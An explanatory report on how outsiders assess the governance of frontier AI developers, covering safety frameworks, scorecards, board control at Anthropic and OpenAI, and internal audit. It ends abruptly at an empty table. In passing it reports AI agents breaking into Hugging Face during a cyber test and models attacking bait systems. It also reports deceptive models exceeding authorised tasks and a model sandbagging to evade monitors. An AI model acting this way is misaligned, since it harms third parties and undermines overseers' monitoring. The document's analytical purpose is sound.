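# Assessing how AI developers govern themselves, and how far this can stand in for testing their models

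## What does it mean to assess a company instead of its model?

Governance assessment means examining an AI company's policies, decision-making, oversight and accountability rather than its models. The companies assessed are frontier developers, the handful, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Most of what outsiders know about the safety of these models comes from model evaluation, in which testers examine what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Governance assessors instead ask who decides on training and release, what the company has promised, whether it keeps those promises and who can overrule it.

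### One release, two questions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after its *Path to Astra* (2026) set out the reasons for the decision. The company had concluded that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity danger in its internal rules. OpenAI still released it because it judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough, though it initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers.

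To judge whether that decision was sound, an outsider has to know what the model can do and whether the company will notice a danger and act on it. OpenAI published a fair amount about what Astra can do, but mainly a chronology of its own conduct. In July, agents running one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest release candidates for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. On 7 August it determined that Astra might be Critical. It restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Meanwhile, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting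 the document that sets out what it must do in such a case.

Later in September the company made the opposite decision about its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that OpenAI shelved the model after internal testers found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor and a tendency to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The tests revealed these problems, but people at OpenAI set the bar, judged the results against it and gave up an October launch. A governance assessor wants to know how dependably the company sets such standards and acts on them.

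### What testers measure

Model evaluations come in three kinds, and OpenAI ran all of them on Astra. In a capability evaluation, testers try to find the most a model can do. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the material might have been in its training data. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported.

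A behaviour evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. With the Hugging Face break-in in mind, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the same cyber test and left bait in the surrounding systems to see whether they would attack those systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, took the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra took it in none. OpenAI cautions that these figures come from tests without the cyber safeguards and do not describe ordinary use.

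In a safeguard evaluation, testers try to get past the protections. In a set of cyber "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse), Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Astra's other layers of protection, such as the automated classifiers that screen traffic, would have to catch the remaining one in twelve or so.

Developers publish results like these in a system card, a report released alongside a model that describes how they tested it and what protections they added. OpenAI produced all the figures above, using tests it designed. They are useful evidence about Astra, but how far readers can rely on them depends partly on the company that produced them.

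### The rules a test result feeds into

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Most frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards or a halt.

Astra crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches this threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, with no human intervention. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The harm OpenAI has in mind is thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For models at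 the lower "High" level, the company promises adequate safeguards before release. For Critical models, it promises them during development too, and the framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

Under the same document, staff run automated tests, with certain scores set in advance as warning signs, and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It weighs all the evidence, not only the scores, and can ask for deeper study, such as attacks on the model by human experts. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The group then reviews a report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the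 decision.

Tests of the model stop being informative here. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, with Astra already under suspicion, the update was still a plan. The post of 1 September describes Astra's new safeguards at length and declares them sufficient under the framework, but it mentions no new version and no published Critical standard. Perhaps the Safety Advisory Group had one in its papers, but someone would have to read them to find out, because testing Astra can't show it.

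Small differences in wording matter when assessing a company. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage of training and use. It adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 text, the group reviewed the capability report on every model in scope. An assessor would want to know whether "may" reflects a change in practice or just loose drafting.

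### Transparency, accountability and mitigation

An assessor can look for at least three qualities that people often treat as one when they speak of "good governance" at an AI company. A company may have one without the others.

Transparency concerns what a company tells outsiders about its models and the reasons for its decisions. Assessors can look for a system card, published on the day of release, that describes the scope of the testing and why the company decided to deploy the model. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish both for major deployments.

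Accountability exists where identifiable people answer for a decision and someone else can challenge or reverse it. Evidence of it is harder for outsiders to find. A good sign would be a written recommendation from the safety group with the leadership's reply attached, especially if the two disagreed. A channel for employees to report breaches of the policy also counts, provided the company can show what it did with the reports.

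Risk mitigation covers whatever the company has done to make harm less likely. An assessor looks for a control that is in operation and has been measured. Since August, for example, OpenAI has required automated monitoring of tool-using training runs and evaluations for all models at Sol's level or above. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. An assessor with access to the alert logs could check whether they did.

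A company can be transparent about a safety measure that has weakened, as OpenAI was when it released Astra. Its release-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), disclosed that Astra's written reasoning, which the company's monitors read for signs of trouble, had become less revealing than Sol's. When testers pushed the model to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected. OpenAI deserves credit for the disclosure, but a rater who combines its transparency and the weakened mitigation into one score loses the most useful part of the information.

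### How the practice developed

The idea that a company and its model need separate scrutiny predates most current frameworks. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) proposed a governance audit of the developer's own processes, a model audit of the language model before anyone builds it into a product, and an application audit of the products built on it. The paper classes the governance audit as process-oriented and the other two as performance-oriented, and argues that the three provide effective assurance only if auditors coordinate them.

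Scoring of companies began in earnest that autumn. On 27 October 2023, just before its AI Safety Summit, the UK government published 42 best practices for frontier developers, and six companies released their safety policies the same day at its request. In a review published by a Cambridge research centre, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and 13 colleagues compared the policies with the practices. They gave each company 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for a "maybe" and 0 for a failure, and at least two people checked every score. Of the 84 possible points, Anthropic earned 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

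The group called its work a rapid review, and its notes on individual companies show that it was scoring written answers. Anthropic lost points mainly because it seems to have read a question about training data as one about users' data. Microsoft lost points for referring readers to a policy that OpenAI had not finished writing. Every company met the practice of conducting safety research, which the reviewers took as a hint that the government had worded the practice too loosely. At the time, Anthropic was the only one of the six with a published framework.

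At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish protocols for evaluating and limiting severe risks. Four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such a protocol. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, compared the twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which lists nine elements and records which policies contain each. All twelve address deployment safeguards, accountability and updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the files that make up the trained model. Nine include capability thresholds, and only seven state an intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate their capabilities.

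Nine of the twelve policies contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development, but only six contain both. Amazon, Naver and xAI have only the deployment condition, Magic and NVIDIA have only the development condition, and Cohere has neither. The counts record only whether a policy includes an element, so a firm commitment and a vague intention count equally. All twelve policies include "accountability", for example, but readers can learn very little from that about who can stop a release.

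### The instruments

Outsiders can now examine a developer in several ways, which differ mainly in how much the assessor gets to see. Document rating requires only the published text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave low marks throughout. A scorecard covers more topics in less depth. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for instance, has 33 indicators in six domains, and the developer's safety framework is only part of what it covers.

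Other instruments need the company's cooperation. In a compliance review, an outside party checks whether a company follows its own framework. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for more demanding audits, in which independent experts use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against outside standards as well as its own. They define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, according to how much confidence an audit supports. AAL-1 is the best current practice, and they do not think the top two levels are feasible yet. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access close to that of an employee. Six METR staff now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI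 Safety Push*.

| Instrument | Who does it | What they can see | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document rating | Outside researchers, such as Stelling and colleagues | The published safety framework | How complete and specific the promises are |
| Scorecard | Outside groups, such as the Future of Life Institute | Mostly public information on many safety practices | How companies compare, as far as disclosure allows |
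| Compliance review | An outside party working with the company | The framework, plus the records and staff the company makes available | Whether the company kept its own rules, however strict or lax |
| Frontier AI audit | Independent auditors | Non-public material: model internals, governance records, staff interviews | Whether safety claims are true and practices meet a standard, at a stated assurance level |
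| Embedded evaluator | Outside staff inside the developer, such as METR at Anthropic | Nearly what an employee sees; at Anthropic, not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | How controls and decisions work in practice, subject to redactions |

### Substitute or complement?

People disagree about how far assessing a company can stand in for testing its models. Part of the case for relying on governance comes from model testers themselves. In January 2025 METR argued that testing before release is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, since a model can be dangerous before it is released. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, because the harm occurred during a test of an unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues add that risk arises from the interaction of software, hardware and governance, so even rigorous evaluations of an isolated model cannot verify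 every safety claim. They also say that governance and safety culture change more slowly than the systems themselves. If that is right, a finding about a company might hold across several models, while a test result can go out of date within weeks.

However, the frameworks depend on test results. OpenAI's rule for Critical models takes effect when somebody finds that a model is Critical, so even a scrupulous company would not know which of its own rules applied if it ran no evaluations. Written commitments are also weak evidence of what a company does. Stelling and colleagues list among their study's limitations that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

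Both camps can accept that each kind of evidence has gaps, but they disagree about whether one kind can fill the gaps in the other. To believe that Astra ignored the bait every time, a reader has to trust OpenAI to have run the test properly and reported the results honestly, which is a judgement about the company. But a reader who wants to know whether OpenAI's procedures produce well-behaved models will eventually have to look at how the models behave.

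## Which parts of a company's governance are examined, and what would good practice look like?

Most of what assessors look for in a developer's governance comes from older industries. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) draws on those industries' practices to set out how an AI developer should organise its decisions about risk. It reduces governance to "who does what" and "who verifies how it is done". A company can answer both questions in a few pages of policy without following it, so an assessor also needs to know what traces each arrangement would leave in the records if people used it.

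### Who decides, and who can object

A risk owner is a senior manager who answers for one risk, such as the theft of a model. Schuett (2022) points out in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that without a risk owner, two teams may each assume that the other is dealing with the risk. An assessor would look for the owner's name in the risk register, the company's running list of known risks, then check that this person knows about the appointment and ask what budget and authority come with it.

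A go/no-go procedure settles in advance who decides whether training or release goes ahead, and on what criteria. It guards against people adjusting the criteria to fit a launch date. The best evidence is dated records showing that the criteria were written down before the results came in. An assessor can learn little from a history in which every model passed on schedule, and more from OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because that meant giving up a launch.

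A management risk committee brings senior people together so that an executive with a product to ship cannot settle a risk question alone. At G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, the members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel, according to Stelling and colleagues. Judging by their titles, none of them is a product manager. An assessor would check whether such a committee works by reading its minutes for disagreements and for plans that changed because of them.

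The chief risk officer runs the risk process and challenges the managers who make the decisions. Campos and colleagues want this person to own no risks, since an executive who has to meet a deadline is badly placed to question it. Among the leading developers, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is closest to this role. However, in the version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the officer both oversees the policy and approves training and release decisions, so it is unclear whether the job is to make these decisions or to check them. The officer's written objections and a record of how management answered them would help to settle this.

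An internal audit team is independent of management, checks whether the company's controls work, and reports to the board. Campos and colleagues warn that without regular independent checks, a risk process can become "purely performative". An effective audit team produces unwelcome findings, and the records show when managers fixed the problems it found.

A board committee for risk or audit oversees management. It exists because executives tend to favour short-term performance, but its members work part-time and know mainly what the executives tell them. An assessor can check how well informed the committee is by picking a past problem and comparing the committee's papers with what staff knew on the same date.

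### How bad news travels

An escalation procedure sets out whom a tester should call when a risk suddenly changes and how quickly that person must act, so that a warning doesn't sit unread over a weekend. OpenAI, for example, sets a 30-minute limit on unexplained alerts. Timestamps from past alerts show whether people responded in time, and drills show whether they are able to do so. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills in its framework.

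Staff need a whistleblowing channel for cases where the normal route fails, perhaps because the person who receives reports is the one they need to report. In the text that Stelling and colleagues read, Anthropic lets staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and commits to a policy that protects them from retaliation and takes complaints about the officer to the board. It also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. These terms are good on paper, whatever extra protection the law gives. But an assessor who finds that nobody has used such a channel can't tell whether staff had nothing to report or didn't trust it. A confidential survey would help, as would finding out what happened to the careers of people who spoke up.

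Incident reporting means telling a regulator or an industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum, about failures. If a developer keeps a failure to itself, others may repeat it. An assessor can compare the internal incident log with the reports the company sent, looking for omissions and delays.

Safety culture is the habits and attitudes that shape everyday decisions about risk. It matters because people several levels below senior management create many of the risks and are often the first to notice them. Each layer of managers has reasons to pass good news upwards, so leaders may hear only a small part of what they need to know. An assessor can't judge this from a policy document, but can learn more by interviewing staff in confidence about one recent problem and finding out when each layer of the company learned of it.

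### Three lines of defence

Many companies in other industries organise these jobs as three lines of defence. The first line is the people directly responsible for the risk, the second is those who oversee and challenge them, and the third is internal audit. In an AI company, Schuett puts research leads and product managers in the first line, reporting to an executive such as the chief technology officer. The second line contains the risk team under the chief risk officer, and any lawyers and compliance staff who only advise. Lawyers who can make the decision themselves belong in the first line. The first two lines are part of management, while internal audit reports directly to the board.

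The three lines of defence model spread through finance after the 2007–2008 crisis. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In 2022, Schuett found no sign that research labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind had adopted it. Most of the frameworks published since then do not mention internal audit.

He expects the three lines model to help AI companies mainly by exposing controls that look sound on paper but fail in practice. It should also give directors a source of information that does not depend on the executives. He admits that this case is theoretical. He found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, and the nearest evidence concerns only internal audit. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers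 of unaudited units. The survey is weak support for such a common practice because it was small and measured perceptions.

Critics of the three lines model in banking say it fails when first-line staff are rewarded for profit, and when second-line staff are too close to them, lack the expertise to challenge them, or see only what first-line staff choose to show them. They add that, with so many people responsible, each may rely on the others to catch problems. The shortage of expertise could be worse at a frontier developer, where the people best able to question a capability test may be the ones who designed it. An assessor who finds all three lines on an organisation chart therefore still has to find out whether the second line has ever changed a decision.

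### Turning a risk tolerance into rules

People who are supposed to challenge a decision need something to measure it against. Campos and colleagues start with a risk tolerance, the most risk a company says in advance that it will accept. In aviation, the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in 114,155 years of continuous flight. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the figure for AI too. Until regulators do, developers set one implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and outsiders cannot see it.

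Preferably, a company defines its risk tolerance as a combination of the probability and severity of harm over a given period. If severity is hard to quantify, the company can instead limit the probability of a scenario, for example by allowing no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

The company cannot measure such a probability directly, so it needs two kinds of measurable indicator. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, often a score on a capability test. A key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards. The company pairs them in if-then rules. In a hypothetical example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the company must maintain security level 3, a set degree of protection against theft of the model. This rule is meant to keep the chance of causing more than $500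 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the company cannot reach the required level of control, it must pause development until it can.

To derive a rule like this, staff first break an attack into steps and estimate the odds of each. They might ask experts which tasks a model would have to master before a criminal gang became ten percentage points more likely to get malware into a large listed company. Staff use those tasks as the test, then work out how strong the controls must be to bring the overall risk back under the tolerance. The condition is R(k, c) ≤ T, where R is the overall risk, k the model's capability, c the strength of the controls and T the tolerance. Risk rises with k and falls with c, so any capability and tolerance imply a minimum level of control. In practice developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so capability is the main thing they can vary.

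The method depends on estimates that nobody can yet make well. Campos and colleagues concede that it is still difficult to quantify the link between test scores and real-world harm. Their example rule is also incomplete, because protection against theft would not stop a paying customer from misusing the model. A company would need a second control for that, and they suggest metrics such as the number of jailbroken requests a month. Still, a rough figure gives critics something specific to dispute, unlike a promise to avoid "severe" harm. Campos and colleagues also want most of this work finished before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to compromise.

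Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from this scheme, and several people worked on both papers. The companies' low marks therefore show how far they are from one group's ideal.

### How an internal audit team could work

Internal audit is standard in listed companies and banks but new to AI labs. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare options for what an internal audit team would examine, who would staff it, how often it would work and what information it could access. They reasoned through these comparisons but did not test them at a developer.

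An audit can cover the model, the systems around it or the governance above it. At the model level, auditors check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect real behaviour and whether filters block harmful output. These checks give the most direct evidence, but they cost the most, slow releases and go out of date fastest as people discover new jailbreaks. At the system level, auditors look at access controls, monitoring and incident response. They can establish whether the company would notice a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. Governance audits cover board oversight, release decisions and the power to override them. They are the cheapest and their findings last longest, but auditors who do nothing else can miss what is happening in the systems. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies but left known security flaws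 unpatched.

In-house auditors know the company and keep confidential information inside it, but outsiders may doubt their independence. If they come from the safety or engineering teams, they may audit controls they helped to design. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to sensitive material and may have a conflict of interest if it also sells the company advice. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixed arrangement in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in specialists and decides how much each may see. This takes more coordination, and it must be clear who is responsible for the findings.

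Deciding how often to audit is harder. Companies in other industries usually audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so the findings of an annual audit could be three models out of date before the next one. Auditors can complete a rapid review in six to eight weeks, but OpenAI released Astra less than two months after the Hugging Face break-in, which left time for about one. Automated tools can check logs and access records continuously, but someone has to verify that the tools work. More frequent audits also take more time from the safety staff whose work the auditors examine.

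The value of an audit depends most on what the auditors can access. Organisation charts and board minutes show what the company intends, and written procedures show how it designed its controls. To learn whether the controls work, auditors need interviews and incident records, and for technical controls they also need logs, raw test results or the model itself. Leaks of technical material could be catastrophic, so Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors access through secure rooms and monitored, time-limited sessions. If a company still refuses access, they say auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they could not check.

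### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public mission alongside shareholders' interests. Its unusual feature is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares that lets it choose directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trust chose one of five directors, rising in stages to three. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. According to the company, existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with it.

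Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows a second centre of power. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the company's seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. That share decides the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board but can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, only through directors willing to do so. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. If he is right, the trust's majority on the board depends on the founders and employees not uniting against it.

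The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The nominating committee shows why assessors should check who a committee's members are and not rely on the word "independent". Because the trust controls the board, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to give a seat to Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister.

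In the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on releases. Neither the trust nor the safety committee normally approves them. The trust receives the decision and the supporting reports before the release and can then object, but the quoted passages give it no veto. Anthropic has since replaced that text, so an assessor would have to check whether the current version keeps this arrangement.

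Since a restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company. Under the company's 2025 framework, leadership can decide on a release without the Safety Advisory Group taking part, but the board can reverse the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The restructuring made the committee a body of the foundation with authority to halt a release, which is a more direct power than Anthropic's trust has. However, the foundation's control over the company's directors was weaker than it looks, because at the time of the restructuring nearly all of the foundation's directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board.

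| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a release? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, in the framework Stelling and colleagues assessed | Company leadership, usually on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
| Who can stop it from above? | The board, through its authority over management | The Safety and Security Committee or the board |
| Who chooses the directors? | The trust chooses a majority; the founders' share decides the rest | The OpenAI Foundation |
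| Who can remove the chief executive? | The board; the trust only by changing directors | The company's board; the foundation only by changing directors |

### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

In November 2023 a nonprofit board of six people controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive without asking investors or staff. On 17 November four of them dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. They gave the public almost no detail.

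Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered to hire Altman and the colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many also had money at stake, since they were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

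A law firm later concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, and that the dispute had not arisen from concerns about product safety. The episode therefore shows that directors can have undisputed legal power and still be unable to make their decision last, but it doesn't show what would happen if a board blocked a dangerous model. The directors needed the staff to keep working and Microsoft to keep supplying computers, and they had not prepared a public case that might have persuaded either. They also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

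An assessor who reads only the company's charter would miss who pays for the computing power, what employees stand to lose if the board intervenes, and whether directors have sources of information besides the chief executive. At Anthropic, the trust's directors have the votes to dismiss a founder, but it is much less certain that they could do so and keep the company functioning, given the founders' voting share and their standing with the staff.

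### A bad test result three days before launch

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Thursday, and its rules require stronger safeguards if the model scores 60% on a hacking test. Earlier runs gave 52%, but on Monday a tester finds that the model scores 68% with better tools.

In a company with the parts described above, the escalation procedure requires her to call the risk owner for cyberattacks, who has an hour to respond and cannot change the threshold. The chief risk officer's team repeats the test overnight to rule out a scoring error and gets 66%. On Tuesday the risk committee checks the matching control indicator and finds that too many jailbreaks still get through. The head of product argues that the new tools are unrealistic and that a rival will launch first. The committee votes to delay. If the chief executive overrules it, the chief risk officer's written objection goes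 to the board committee that evening, and the board can reverse the decision. If somebody hides the result before it reaches the board, the tester can go to the board through the whistleblowing channel. Internal audit has no part in the decision, but months later it samples the records to check whether people followed the procedure.

This company can still make the wrong decision. The delay may be a costly response to a false alarm, or the board may back down when senior engineers threaten to quit.

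In a company without these parts, the tester messages her manager, who is also responsible for the launch. The safety and security teams each assume the other is handling cyber risk. There is no written threshold, so people argue about whether 68% is a bad score. The manager asks for another run with the original tools, which gives 54%, and tells the chief executive that the results are mixed and that the team will keep monitoring. The launch goes ahead on Thursday. The directors learn about it from the news, and the company reports the score as 54% in the system card.

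## What can be learned from public documents and scorecards?

An outsider who read that company's system card would see a hacking score of 54% and a launch that went ahead on schedule. Most people who assess AI companies have similarly limited information. They rely on the published safety framework, the system cards, some press coverage and the company's written answers to a questionnaire. A few groups turn this material into scores. These scores measure something narrower than how safe each company is, and the way they are calculated shows what that is.

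### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, produced the most detailed of these ratings. It scores companies on four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company looks for ways its models could cause harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and how it turns that into measurable thresholds. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions, who challenges them and who checks afterwards. Within each dimension, the team weighted the criteria by how important it thought they were.

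A company could get one of seven scores on each criterion. A framework that doesn't mention the matter gets 0%, a bare mention gets 10%, and a partial treatment with little detail gets 25%. The higher scores are 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because telling silence from a passing mention takes more precision than separating levels in the middle. A company also earns less for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will".

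One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores to check that the companies were treated equally. Scoring twelve companies on 65 criteria required 780 judgements. For each one, the team published its reasoning, quotations from the framework and a suggestion for improvement.

| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment |
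|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 26% | 21% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 32% | 28% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 23% | 27% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 22% | 21% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 7% | 13% | 28% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 11% | 16% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
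| Magic | 11% | 10% | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 16% | 17% | 21% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 75% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and no company reached 50% in any dimension. The median was 18%, so the typical framework falls between a bare mention and a partial treatment.

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it adopted, on every criterion, the best practice found at any of the twelve companies. It is 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that companies could do much better without inventing anything new. That is a fair inference about what companies can write down, but it is less sure that they could all follow through. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five that the team counts as leading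 developers, and the team acknowledges that a company with less capable models may face less pressure to act on its more ambitious promises.

### Who decides, and who checks

Governance has the widest gap between the median (20%) and the ceiling (75%). For risk analysis and evaluation, the median is 17% and the ceiling only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the two dimensions have different problems. Banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago how to run risk committees and internal audits, so AI companies could copy them. There is less to copy for risk analysis, because it may be that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk from a frontier model properly.

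The governance score covers six groups of criteria: decision-making (25%), advice and challenge (20%), audit (20%), oversight from above management (20%), culture (10%) and transparency (5%). Companies do best on the rules for deciding whether to go ahead with training or release, where ten of the twelve score at least 50%. They do much worse on anything that would let someone question those decisions. The median score is zero both for having an executive risk officer and for having a management-level risk committee.

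Seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft scores highest, at 50%, for a sentence that places its framework under the company's ordinary governance procedures, "including independent internal audit". Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA are listed companies, which normally have internal auditors, so their zeros probably mean that their AI frameworks don't include the audit team. An assessor would want to know whether a company's internal auditors ever look at AI risk, and neither Microsoft's 50% nor Amazon's zero shows this.

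Companies promise outside review more often. G42 gets 90% for annual external audits, and Anthropic gets 75% for a roughly yearly third-party review, but Anthropic's text limits the reviewer to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that staff held every meeting on time but would not have to judge whether the decisions made there were sensible.

### What an average hides

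A single oversight score can hide large differences between companies. Stelling and colleagues give equal weight to whether a board committee oversees risk decisions and whether any body outside the board does. Anthropic scores 25% on the first criterion, because its framework involves the board but names no risk committee, and 75% on the second for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI scores 90% on the first for its Safety and Security Committee and zero on the second.

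Anthropic: (25 + 75) ÷ 2 = 50%

OpenAI: (90 + 0) ÷ 2 = 45%

Best of each: (90 + 75) ÷ 2 = 82.5%, which rounds to 83%

The two companies have almost the same scores, though they rely on quite different bodies. Naver, a South Korean internet company, ties with OpenAI at 90% and zero.

Whether it's fair to compare the averages, 50 for Anthropic and 45 for OpenAI, depends on how the two bodies work together. If either body can stop a dangerous release on its own, a company needs only one to be good, so the higher score should count, and OpenAI leads by 90 to 75. If a company needs both, perhaps because each has to watch the other, the lower score should count, and Anthropic leads by 25 to zero. Averaging assumes that strength in one body makes up for weakness in the other, point for point, which is a strange assumption about the power to stop a release. SaferAI does use the higher of two scores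 in some other cases where a company can reach the same goal by different routes.

No company has the 83% arrangement, and one that adopted it might find it awkward, because a board committee and an outside trust with overlapping powers would need a rule for which one prevails when they disagree.

The weights also limit how much oversight affects the overall score. Oversight is a fifth of governance and governance is a quarter of the total, so each of the two oversight criteria is worth 2.5% of the overall score. Covering the risks commonly listed in the research literature is worth 5%. Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee. If the company's framework had described such a committee well enough to raise the relevant oversight score from 25% to 90%, Anthropic's overall score would have risen by only 1.6 points, from 34% to about 36%. G42 scores zero on both oversight criteria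 and still finishes above OpenAI on governance, 38% to 35%, largely because of its management committee and external audits.

### A rubric that asks whether the framework would work

Before the SaferAI paper, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a shorter list of much harder questions. The rubric, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, has seven criteria, each graded from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"), and 21 indicators to guide the graders.

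| Group | Criterion | Question for the grader |
|---|---|---|
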